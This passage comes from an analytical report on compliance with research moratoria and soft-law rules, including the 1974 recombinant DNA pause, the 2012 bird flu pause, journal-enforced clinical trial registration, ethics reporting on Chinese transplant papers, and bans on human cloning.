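| From June 1976 | NIH guidelines | NIH, as funder | Two by the end of 1980 |

The purely voluntary pause therefore lasted a little over seven months.

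### Did everyone stop?

Historians agree that scientists observed the recombinant DNA pause. The National Library of Medicine calls it "universally observed", and *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study written to draw lessons for AI safety, reaches the same conclusion. Robert Cook-Deegan, a physician and policy scholar, examined the question in 1997 for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which was then advising President Clinton on human cloning. He wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that he knew of no violation in the voluntary phase.

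The absence of known violations is only limited evidence that scientists complied, because in 1974 nobody had the job of looking for violations. Some scientists in the same community had recently broken a milder promise. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had created hybrid viruses that he thought might be hazardous, and from about 1972 NIH shared them only with scientists who signed an agreement on precautions. Fredrickson notes that a number of the signers did not keep to it.

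A secret experiment, however, would have been of little use to an ambitious biologist. Credit goes to whoever publishes first, and a paper reporting a Type 2 experiment from the autumn of 1974 would have revealed that the laboratory had broken the pause. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that no laboratory completed a forbidden experiment of any importance during those months, though failed or preliminary attempts would have left no published record.

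There is also some direct evidence, rare in this subject, of what would have happened without the letter. Laboratories had been asking for plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, wrote to the signatories a month after the letter appeared and sent copies to hundreds of colleagues. He pledged to cease Type 1 experiments that he was "currently engaged in" and not to begin any of Type 2. His reply is written evidence from the time that a capable researcher stopped work already under way. Berg's own restraint is not evidence of the letter's effect, since he had postponed his experiment almost three years earlier.

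So the Berg letter did constrain some researchers. It is impossible to say how many, or how long they would have held back without the Asilomar meeting and the NIH rules that followed.

### Breaches under the NIH rules

Cook-Deegan examined three cases from the years when NIH could withhold money. He concluded that two were real breaches and that the third resulted from confusion over paperwork.

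The first involved the race to clone the gene for rat insulin. Under the guidelines, scientists could use a new plasmid only after the NIH director had certified it. In January 1977 the NIH advisory committee provisionally approved a plasmid called pBR322 but wanted more data before certification. UCSF heard the news by telephone, and Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months, thought this meant he could use it. Peter Seeburg, another postdoctoral researcher there, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

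Ullrich confirmed on 2 March that he had the insulin gene. On 19 March, after the head of the laboratory had discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then cloned the gene again with an older plasmid that NIH certified in April, and the university announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt. A reporter for *Science* made the breach public on 30 September. Senate hearings followed, but the university and NIH both decided on "no further action".

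Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent, but by his own chronology Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified pBR322, almost four weeks before he confirmed his success. The drug company Eli Lilly later argued in a patent case that the scientists had used the plasmid knowingly. In 1995 a federal judge questioned the earlier investigations and the university's account of its work. An appeals court reversed the finding of misconduct in 1997 but still held the insulin patent invalid on other grounds. The rule did little for safety here, since pBR322 turned out to be safer than the plasmid that replaced it.

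The second case concerned Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had served on the committee that drafted the guidelines and called the dangers "imaginary". NIH required a signed memorandum of agreement covering each laboratory's recombinant DNA work. Through a freedom of information request, the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, found that NIH had none on file for Thomas's experiments. Thomas had to suspend his NIH-funded recombinant DNA work for five months while Harvard and NIH investigated. They found that he had followed the safety rules throughout and that Harvard had failed to forward an agreement. None of the researchers interviewed from his laboratory said that he had broken the guidelines. Thomas had complied with rules he thought pointless, which suggests that fear of losing grants or embarrassing colleagues was enough to make him comply.

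The third case was deliberate. Martin Cline, a senior haematologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by inserting genes into patients' cells. The NIH guidelines covered any experiment with recombinant molecules made with federal money. Federal rules on human subjects also required approval from his university's ethics committee, even for work abroad. The committee had been considering his proposal since May 1979, and all four of its outside advisers thought a human trial was premature. In July 1980 Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy, both with the blood disease thalassaemia. He had told the patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. The UCLA committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished in Italy.

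After rumours reached NIH, a bioethicist there telephoned Cline, who denied everything. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new applications. Both patients survived for more than a decade, with the help of other treatments. Cline's more serious offence was breaking the rules on human subjects, which were binding regulations by then, so his case also shows that binding rules can fail to stop a determined person.

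In all three cases the public found out through journalists or campaigners, not through the reports the guidelines required. The UCSF breach stayed out of the press for about six months, nearly as long as the voluntary pause lasted, which is another reason not to read much into the clean record of 1974. There were two known breaches in the four and a half years to the end of 1980, or about 0.26 per seven months. At that rate, a seven-month pause would have roughly a three in four chance of passing without a breach, and the chance would have been higher in 1974 because far fewer laboratories could do the work. The record therefore gives no reason to think that scientists obeyed the letter better or worse than the rules tied to funding.

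Cook-Deegan concluded that research moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals". He thought scientists had complied at first because they feared the organisms, and later because they understood that the field could lose its freedom after a scandal. He expected that more people would have broken the guidelines if they had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically doubtful. He argued that the UCSF affair showed how much a rule can matter when scientists are competing, because the rule changed who could use the best tools and when, and lawyers were still fighting over the consequences twenty years later.

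### Why restraint was cheap

Several features of the case made it easy to hold back, and most of them are uncommon.

The scientists themselves were among the people at risk. Berg gave up his experiment partly because he could not be sure that he and his staff were safe. In the hospital research of the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, the patients bore the danger, and doctors were slow to see a problem. Peterson (2010) explains in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that many of the new gene splicers had trained as biochemists and had little experience with microbes. They therefore took seriously a warning from colleagues who knew about infection.

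The field was also small, and its leaders were the first to accept the pause. Many of the scientists able to do the work could fit into one conference hall, and they depended on each other for enzymes, plasmids and favourable reviews. Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter, though they had more to gain than almost anyone from continuing the work. A young researcher who ignored it would have offended several future Nobel laureates and people likely to judge his next grant application.

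The pause also had a natural end, because the signatories of the Berg letter had asked a question that experiments could answer and had named a meeting at which to review progress. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve moratoria and distinguished those that buy time to assess a risk from those that mark a conflict of principle or serve as a bargaining device. The Berg letter fits the first type well. Cook-Deegan contrasts the recombinant DNA pause with research on human fetuses, where members of Congress disagreed about moral standing, which no laboratory result could settle.

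Fear of legislation kept scientists compliant after 1975. By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard, had imposed its own moratorium. None of the federal bills became law, but Cook-Deegan thinks one might have if news of the UCSF breach had come out that spring. The risk that a breach could lead to legislation gave everyone in the field a reason to want their colleagues to behave.

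The rules did not stay strict for long. NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, which felt slow to the scientists, and by early 1979 even Singer was complaining. But the evidence kept suggesting that the research was safe, and NIH relaxed the rules rapidly in the early 1980s. By about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together set the research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". This is an informed guess from someone who approved of the process, and it covers the guidelines as well as the pause. The letter alone can account for a delay of only about seven months, and only in two types of experiment. At UCSF, less than twelve weeks passed between Ullrich's first success and the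 announcement of the second.

We don't know what would have happened if the evidence had pointed the other way. Grace finds it unclear whether the same scientists could have stopped the field indefinitely, given how much they wanted to continue and how many of them believed that nobody should restrict science. The pause they agreed to was short, as they had expected.

Companies provide a partial test of whether scientists followed the NIH guidelines only to keep their grants, because the guidelines did not bind privately funded research. Both Cook-Deegan and Grace report that industry followed them anyway, and by 1980 firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily submitting plans to the NIH committee. This suggests that grant conditions were not the only reason for compliance. But the companies also had reason to fear lawsuits and new laws, and approval from a respected committee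 was useful to them. Neither Cook-Deegan nor Grace counts the private laboratories that complied.

### What the scientists left out

The organisers confined the Asilomar meeting to the risk of accidents. They deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, although one working group added a statement urging a treaty against military uses. On the third morning participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the meeting.

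Yi (2025) notes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that critics have since described the meeting as technocratic and exclusive. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, places Asilomar's legacy less in its rules than in the idea that scientists should govern themselves. There is good evidence that self-government was one of the aims. The lawyers' warnings helped to produce the final vote, and scientists much preferred NIH guidelines that they had largely written themselves to an act of Congress. Their concern about safety may still have been sincere, but part of what looks like obedience to an ethical text was an effort to avoid legislation.

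The narrow agenda probably also helped the pause succeed. A request to postpone two types of experiment for a few months is easy to understand and grant. A declaration on eugenics and germ warfare would have asked the same people to permanently give up possible uses of their work, and 150 of them probably would not have agreed on a text so quickly.

Commercial interests were involved early. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied to patent the basic technique that Cohen and Boyer had developed. According to Yi, Berg already knew of the effort. The filing did not breach the letter, which covered only experiments, and Stanford argued that owning the patent would help it promote safe use. Yi finds little sign of such promotion in the race for insulin that followed. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. Scientists could evidently refrain from an experiment while preparing to profit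 from the field, which suggests that the pause required them to give up less than its reputation implies.

### The bird flu pause of 2012

Influenza researchers tried a similar pause almost four decades later. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely passed from one person to another. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked journals to leave out the details of how the teams had made the viruses.

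On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* that for 60 days they would not try to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments consider how to oversee it.

The pause lasted a year, about six times as long as planned. On 23 January 2013, forty scientists declared it over in countries whose governments had decided the conditions for doing the work. They said researchers in the United States, and US-funded researchers elsewhere, should wait for the US government's decision. The Department of Health and Human Services published its criteria for funding such studies the following month.

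As in 1974, the scientists who stopped in 2012 included those with the most to lose. But the two leading teams had already done their main experiments, and they published the results in May and June, during the pause. The signatories were also under heavy public criticism and had good reason to fear restrictions. No one inspected their laboratories. The pause probably delayed some follow-up studies, but governments and funders were still arguing over the rules, so it is hard to tell how many studies the researchers would have begun in 2012 without the pause.

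In October 2014 the US government imposed a pause of its own, after a series of accidents unrelated to these experiments at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. NIH identified about twenty affected projects and later let roughly half continue. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a new review system.

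The government's pause lasted more than three times as long as the scientists' own and did not need their agreement. It also produced a list of named projects that stopped, which is much better evidence of constraint than a letter of intent. But it could not stop work in laboratories outside the United States that did not use American money, whereas the 2012 signatories came from several countries and spoke for their own laboratories, regardless of who funded them.

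### Mirror bacteria

The most recent request of this kind concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody knew how to build when the request was made. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. Their proteins, for example, are made from left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. They did not ask for a halt to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

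Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who co-wrote the call, had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks. Like Curtiss in 1974, she had both the skill and a plan to do the work. But she decided before the call was published, so her decision is evidence that the argument persuaded experts, rather than that the published text had an effect. At meetings in 2025, scientists debated which research to allow, and in particular whether to allow a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the machines that make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would be useful to chemists but also a large step towards a mirror cell.

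The call, two years old at the end of 2026, estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so there would probably be none yet even if every laboratory had ignored it. For now, the better measure of its effect is whether funders turn down proposals and whether capable laboratories drop projects they had already begun.

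## Journals as enforcers: trial registration and ethics reporting

Medical editors can influence researchers by refusing papers, because most academic researchers need publications to advance. Since 2005, the editors of several leading journals have used this power to make researchers register clinical trials in advance. Registry entries and papers are both dated, so outsiders can count how many trials complied, and few other rules in research ethics have such good compliance data.

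### How the rule works

Before the first participant enrols in a trial, the researchers enter it in a public online registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States. The entry names the treatment and the primary outcome, meaning the main result they will use to judge the treatment, and the registry issues a number. When the researchers submit a paper, the journal asks for the number. An editor can then look up the entry and check that it was made before the first participant enrolled. If the entry is missing or late, the editor is supposed to reject the paper.

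Registration makes it harder to hide disappointing results. Suppose researchers test whether a heart drug prevents deaths, find that it does not, and then notice that patients taking it had less chest pain. Without registration, they could publish only the chest pain result, or nothing, and readers would never learn that the drug had failed to prevent deaths. If the registry entry lists deaths as the original outcome, anyone can see that the paper reports a different one.

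The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which represents about a dozen journals, announced a trial registration rule in September 2004. *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* reports that the editors would not consider any trial that began enrolling from 1 July 2005 unless the researchers had registered it first. Researchers had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. The World Medical Association added a similar clause to the Declaration of Helsinki in October 2008.

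Both texts are soft law, but the editors controlled something that researchers wanted, and the World Medical Association did not.

### The 2005 deadline

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the registry's entries before and after the deadline. The total rose by 73% in under five months, from 13,153 to 22,714, largely because of a burst of entries in the weeks around 13 September. Most of these studies tested a treatment, and the figures for that group show who responded:

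| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

The Declaration of Helsinki cannot explain the jump, because its clause on registration was added three years later. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, the registry had passed 40,000 trials by 2007, which was also before the clause existed.

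Other events may have contributed to the rise in registrations. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, had opened it to a wider range of trials in October 2004, and drug industry associations had encouraged registration in January 2005. There had also been scandals over undisclosed safety problems with the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil. None of this explains why registrations peaked in the weeks around the editors' deadline. Universities and foundations could have used the wider registry from October 2004, yet seven months later they had only 273 treatment trials in it. That figure is a rough guide to how few they would have registered without the deadline.

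Records from a Japanese registry also fit this explanation. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports a peak of 112 entries in September 2005, followed by fewer than 40 a month until May 2008. Registrations began to rise in June 2008, four months before the Helsinki clause, and grew quickly from April 2009, when new national research guidelines requiring registration took effect. The clause may have encouraged some of this growth, but the national guidelines fit the timing better.

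A 1997 law already required American companies to register trials that tested whether drugs worked against serious or life-threatening conditions, if the trials came under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) system for investigational drugs. In mid-2004 the FDA found that companies had registered only 66% of the trials the law covered. Between May and October 2005, company entries rose from 2,010 to 3,516 for trials under the FDA system and from 77 to 1,348 for trials outside it. The editors' deadline seems to have improved compliance with the law as well as with their own rule, although some of the new entries would have appeared anyway.

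Zarin and colleagues could not calculate a compliance rate because nobody knew the total number of trials. They also found many entries of little use. In May, the drug company Merck had given a vague name such as "investigational drug" in 120 of its 132 entries, but by October it had corrected all but one. Novartis filled in the optional field for the primary outcome in only 8 of 239 new entries, while Pfizer did so in 221 of 224. When the ten largest drug companies filled in that field, only 31% of the entries gave both a specific measure and a time for taking it. The threat of refusal made companies register, but some disclosed as little as they could.

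### Trials published in 2018

The largest test came more than a decade later. *Prospective registration and reporting of trial number in randomised clinical trials* (Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues, 2020) examined 10,500 reports of randomised trials (in which chance decides who gets which treatment) published in 2,105 journals in 2018. Of these reports, 71.2% included a valid registration number. Of the 7,218 registered trials with usable dates, researchers had registered only 41.7% by the day enrolment began.

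The 41.7% figure overstates compliance because it leaves out 3,027 papers that had no registration number. If none of the trials in those papers had been registered on time, the overall rate would be about 29%. Al-Durra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 16% of such trials were in fact registered. If the same were true here, and those trials were registered on time as often as the others, the rate would be about 31%.

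In ICMJE member journals, 95.5% of papers gave a trial registration number, compared with 76.5% in journals that said they followed ICMJE recommendations and 66.0% in other journals. Timely registration was much less common. Among registered trials, 61.3% of those in member journals were registered on time. In journals that said they followed the recommendations, the figure was 41.4%, no better than the overall average.

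Editors can easily see whether a paper has a registration number, but they have to look up the registry entry to check the registration date, and few seem to do so. In a 2014 survey of journals that said they followed the recommendations, only 18% of editors compared papers with their registry entries, and 67% would consider a trial that had been registered late. Even the member journals broke their own rules. They published 286 trials with late registrations, although the committee requires both the authors and the editors to explain any exception. The authors explained the delay in eight cases, and the researchers found no statement from an editor in any.

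An author can therefore appear to comply by registering just before publication. He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, also registered his trial late. In the 2018 sample, 723 trials were registered within a year of the paper's submission, and 85% of them were late. Al-Durra and colleagues suspect that researchers register when they decide to publish. That is plausible, but the 85% is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because any trial that took more than a year and was registered in its final year would be late whatever the motive.

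Timely registration does not guarantee an honest report either. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* found that researchers had registered only 21% of 1,070 trials on time. Of the trials registered on time, 48% had a major discrepancy between the registry entry and the published paper.

### Do journals change behaviour or just sort papers?

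The difference in on-time registration between member journals and other journals does not measure the rule's effect. Well-organised teams probably register on time and also get into better journals. Strict journals may also reject trials that were registered late, which other journals then publish. Studies of treaties face the same selection problem.

In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) tracked papers submitted to *The BMJ*, an ICMJE member journal. They identified 176 trials submitted between 2019 and 2021 whose authors had not registered them properly. Most had registered late, by a median of 193 days, and 23 had not registered at all. Journals published 155 of the 176 (88%), including one in *The BMJ*, whose authors had a credible excuse. Of the 155, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow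 the ICMJE's recommendations, and only 24 of the papers openly admitted the problem.

Refusal by *The BMJ* evidently did not prevent these trials from being published. The median time from submission to publication elsewhere was twelve months, though *The BMJ* rejects most submissions and would have delayed many of these papers anyway. Blanco and colleagues also asked authors who had registered trials late about the timing, and 60 of the 72 who answered wrongly said they had registered in advance. Some may have misunderstood the question or thought that ethics committee approval counted as registration.

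The rule may still have an effect, because researchers who registered on time for fear of refusal would not appear among the rejected papers. The jump in registrations in 2005 suggests that there were many of them. But the threat is weaker than the policy implies, because the ICMJE has no way to check whether journals follow its recommendations. In April 2025 it stopped publishing its list of journals that claimed to follow them because of doubts about the list's accuracy.

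More recent figures are better but uneven. Mongin, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Registration of Trials*, found that 73.2% of rheumatology trials published in 2022 were registered on time, allowing 30 days' grace, compared with 13.3% (two of fifteen) in 2009. Even in journals that supported the ICMJE's policy, 16% of the 2022 trials were not registered on time. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* examined 149 published trials of COVID-19 treatments and found timely registration for 69% in journals that followed the policy and 26% in others. *Reporting of Trial Registration Numbers in Publications of Vaccine Randomized Clinical Trials* examined 2,174 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found a registration number in 98.1% of those in ICMJE member journals and 85.4% of those in journals with no tie to the committee. The samples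 differ too much to show a single trend, but papers in the top journals now almost always give a registration number, even though their trials are less consistently registered on time.

### Why researchers register late

*Prospective registration trends, reasons for retrospective registration* (2018) covers 9,450 trials in the Australian and New Zealand registry. The share registered on time rose from 48% in 2006 to 63% in 2012, then levelled off at around 64%. The rise had already begun when the Helsinki clause appeared, and it stopped well short of full compliance, so the clause was at best one influence among several.

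The same study surveyed researchers who had registered late, and 84 of the 149 who replied (56%) said they had not been aware of the requirement. The true figure may be lower, because not knowing a rule is easier to admit than ignoring it. But even if only half of the 84 were telling the truth, many people were running trials without knowing the rule. By 2010, when the earliest of these researchers registered, it had been journal policy for five years and part of the Declaration of Helsinki for more than a year. Mongin and colleagues got similar answers in rheumatology, though only 42 of the 365 people they contacted about late registration took part.

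Of the Australian and New Zealand respondents, 74% said linking registration to ethics approval would help. An ethics committee sees a trial before it starts, when the researchers can still register on time, but a journal editor usually sees it years later and can only punish them for not having done so. The Swiss study *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* found that researchers gave lack of enforcement by ethics committees as one reason for not registering.

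An early check might lead more trials to register on time. In the European Union, a national regulator completes each register entry as part of authorising the trial. In the 2018 sample, 81 of the 87 trials in the EU register (93.1%) had registered on time, compared with 61.3% in the member journals. That is a small number of trials, though, and they may have been unusually well run.

Some American researchers were probably working to the government's registration deadline rather than the journals'. US rules allow registration up to 21 days after enrolment begins, which is later than the journals permit. Among trials that missed the journals' deadline, 25.5% of American ones had registered within those 21 days, compared with 18.1% of trials elsewhere.

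### A federal law without fines

A binding rule that the government seldom enforced makes a useful comparison. In 2007 Congress required the people responsible for many trials of drugs and medical devices to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law leaves out early safety trials of drugs and most studies of behaviour. The FDA can fine violators, originally up to $10,000 a day. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* reports that by 2025 the maximum had risen with inflation to $14,724 per study per day. Over a year, that would come to about $5.4 million.

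In the law's early years, only about one trial in five complied, and *The TrialsTracker* (2016) noted that the FDA had never fined anyone. The agency had begun sending warnings called pre-notices in 2013. According to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, it had sent 232 by April 2026, about 18 a year, and had followed up with eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. Columbia Gorge News reported that spring that none had led to a fine. A campaign group had petitioned the agency to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, according to the FDA's reply (2024).

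On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not completed the registry's quality checks, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reported that 29.6% of the trials required to report results had none, by the FDA's internal count. An FDA spokesperson told RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, that the letters were meant "to promote voluntary compliance". In October the agency sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's (2026) *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

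Compliance therefore seems to have risen from about 20% to about 70% without any fines. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one measured whether results appeared within a year and, as the law firm King & Spalding points out, the FDA did not disclose what period its count covered. But compliance probably did improve. Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017, the National Institutes of Health sent over 300 letters to institutions that held its grants, and researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science began publishing the names of sponsors whose trial results were overdue. A law can evidently change behaviour without fines, though this one did so slowly and with the help of other pressure.

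Companies complied with the same law much more often when they needed the FDA's approval for a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked at trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that the FDA had approved. All 41 trials covered by the law had posted results, compared with 10 of 101 earlier trials. The earlier trials are a poor comparison because the registry had no section for results before the law. Other trials under the same law are a better one, and most of their results were late or missing in those years. The 41 trials came from companies with large legal departments, so the FDA's power over approvals does not explain all of the difference.

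| Rule | Legally binding? | Who can check, and when | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a registration number (ICMJE member journals) | No | Editors, before publication | 95.5% |
| Register before enrolment (ICMJE member journals) | No | Editors, after the trial | 61.3% |
| Register before enrolment (EU register) | Yes | Regulators, before the trial | 93.1% |
| Post results (US trials in general, 2026) | Yes | The FDA, after the trial, seldom with action | About 70% |
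| Post results (trials behind certain drug approvals) | Yes | The FDA, around the time of approval | 100% |

Typing a number into a paper takes seconds, while posting results takes many hours and may embarrass a company. Even so, whether a rule was legally binding did not by itself predict compliance well in these cases. Compliance was highest where researchers had to show something to someone who could withhold publication, permission or approval.

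### Transplant papers from China

Journals also ask for evidence that research was ethical, but they have sometimes failed badly at this. Since 1975 the Declaration of Helsinki has included a provision that editors should not publish research that violates its principles. For years, most organs for transplants in China came from executed prisoners, who could not freely consent. International professional standards ban publishing research that uses material from executed prisoners or lacks donors' consent or ethics committee approval.

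In 2019 Wendy Rogers, an Australian ethicist, and colleagues tested whether journals had applied these standards. They reviewed 445 studies of heart, liver and lung transplants published in English-language journals between 2000 and 2017, as they explained in The Medical Republic's *Whose hearts, livers and lungs are transplanted in China?* The studies covered 85,477 transplants.

| What the paper reported | Papers | Share of 445 |
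|---|---|---|
| Approval from an ethics committee | 324 | 73% |
| Whether organs came from executed prisoners | 33 | 7% |
| Donors' consent | 6 | 1% |

Authors and editors were used to statements about ethics approval, which normally concern the living patients in a study. The donors were dead and not formally research subjects, so a paper could satisfy the usual checklist without mentioning them. Missing statements do not prove that every organ came from a prisoner, but some of the statements that did appear were hard to believe. Nineteen papers stated that no prisoners' organs were used, yet the 2,688 transplants they described took place before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme.

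Some editors had tried to close this gap earlier. In 2012 Caplan, Rockman and Turka announced that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* would no longer consider papers on human transplants unless the authors could provide evidence of the donors' consent. Most of the journals in the review evidently did not require this.

After Rogers and colleagues called for retractions, *PLOS ONE* asked authors for documents and withdrew at least ten papers between July and November 2019. According to the *Retraction* (2019) of a study of liver cancer patients, the authors said most of the organs transplanted at their hospital from 2004 to 2008 came from executed prisoners. Other authors had written that all donations were voluntary but could not produce consent forms, as in the *Retraction* (2019) of a paper on predicting survival. The first author of a study of blood products said the team had been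 given only the donors' age, sex and blood type, according to its *Retraction* (2019). Another *Retraction* (2019) shows that the ethics approval was dated after the researchers had begun recruiting patients.

These answers came within months of the journal's request, and editors could have asked the same questions before publication. Ten papers would be about 2% of the 445. Other journals also retracted some, but most of the studies have not been retracted. Journals are still retracting papers. In August 2026 another journal retracted a study of transplants from 2002 to 2007 after the authors failed to answer questions about the donors.

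The retractions could not have protected the donors. *Legal Framework on Organ Donation and Transplantation in China* (2026) records China's announcement that it would stop using organs from executed prisoners on 1 January 2015. *PLOS ONE* acted more than four years after that date. Earlier refusals by journals may have added to the foreign pressure for the change, but so few journals asked about donors that most Chinese surgeons could publish without having to provide that information.

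## Human cloning and the fourteen-day limit on embryo research

Nobody has shown that a cloned human baby exists, and as far as anyone knows, no laboratory has grown a human embryo past its fourteenth day. Scientists seem to have obeyed the international rules on cloning and embryo culture far better than the rules on registering trials, but for much of the time these rules have existed, nobody knew how to break them. Cloning also allows a useful comparison, because governments agreed about cloned babies but disagreed about cloned embryos for research, although both start with the same procedure.

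### The procedure and the texts

Scientists clone embryos by somatic cell nuclear transfer. A scientist removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from an egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. Chemicals or a pulse of electricity then start the egg dividing. After five or six days, a successful embryo is a hollow ball of cells. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer it to a womb to produce a child. In research cloning, scientists study it in the laboratory or take stem cells from it, which destroys it.

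In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. President Clinton quickly barred federal money for human cloning and asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for advice. In its *Recommendations of the Commission*, published that June, the commission called any attempt to create a child this way morally unacceptable "at this time", mainly because it was unsafe. It asked private clinics and companies to comply voluntarily with the intent of the federal funding ban. It also asked Congress to pass a law against such attempts that would require a review after three to five years, but Congress never did.

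UNESCO adopted its genome declaration in November 1997. Article 11 states that practices contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning, "shall not be permitted", and invites states to take the necessary measures.

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Almost every government shared that aim, but a group that included the United States and Costa Rica wanted to ban research cloning as well. After nearly four years of argument, the UN General Assembly settled for a declaration, adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls on states to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Opponents of research cloning could read this as a total ban, while a government that did not think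 creating a five-day-old cloned embryo violated human dignity could read it as placing no limit on research. Harris (2018), in *Recognizing and Legitimizing the Transnational Scientific Governance of Human Gene Editing*, credits a network of science academies with helping to dilute the text until it effectively banned nothing.

### Claims of cloned babies

In January 2001 Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, and Panayiotis Zavos, a reproductive physiologist in Kentucky, announced that they would clone babies for infertile couples. That August they defended the plan before a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. Brigitte Boisselier of the company Clonaid also defended human cloning there. Clonaid had ties to the Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created life on Earth.

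Antinori said in 2002 that a woman was carrying a clone due the following January, but he never produced a child. On 27 December 2002 Boisselier announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. She promised independent DNA tests, which could have settled the matter within days, but they never took place. Zavos said in January 2004 that he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman, who did not become pregnant. In 2009 he claimed to have transferred eleven cloned embryos to four women, none of whom gave birth.

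If Zavos was telling the truth, the ban on reproductive cloning was much less effective than it seems, because he broke it repeatedly and failed only for biological reasons. He was likely to fail. The team that made Dolly started with 277 reconstructed eggs, transferred 29 embryos to ewes and got one lamb. If each human embryo had the same 1-in-29 chance, eleven transfers would produce no baby about 68% of the time. The real odds of a birth were probably much worse, since no one obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013.

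Primates proved harder to clone than sheep. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer from body cells. The team transferred 79 embryos made with cells from a fetus to 21 females, and two healthy babies were born. It also transferred 181 embryos made with cells from an adult to 42 females, but the two babies born died soon afterwards. Anyone hoping to clone a living adult human would have to use adult cells, and would need dozens of women willing to carry a pregnancy that would probably fail.

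National bans are another explanation. UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008) lists laws bearing on cloning or embryo research in more than fifty countries and territories. France treats reproductive cloning as a crime against the human species, punishable by up to thirty years in prison. Some of the laws, such as Germany's of 1990 and Iceland's of May 1996, predate both Dolly and the UNESCO declaration. Britain rushed through its ban in late 2001, after a court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the existing law.

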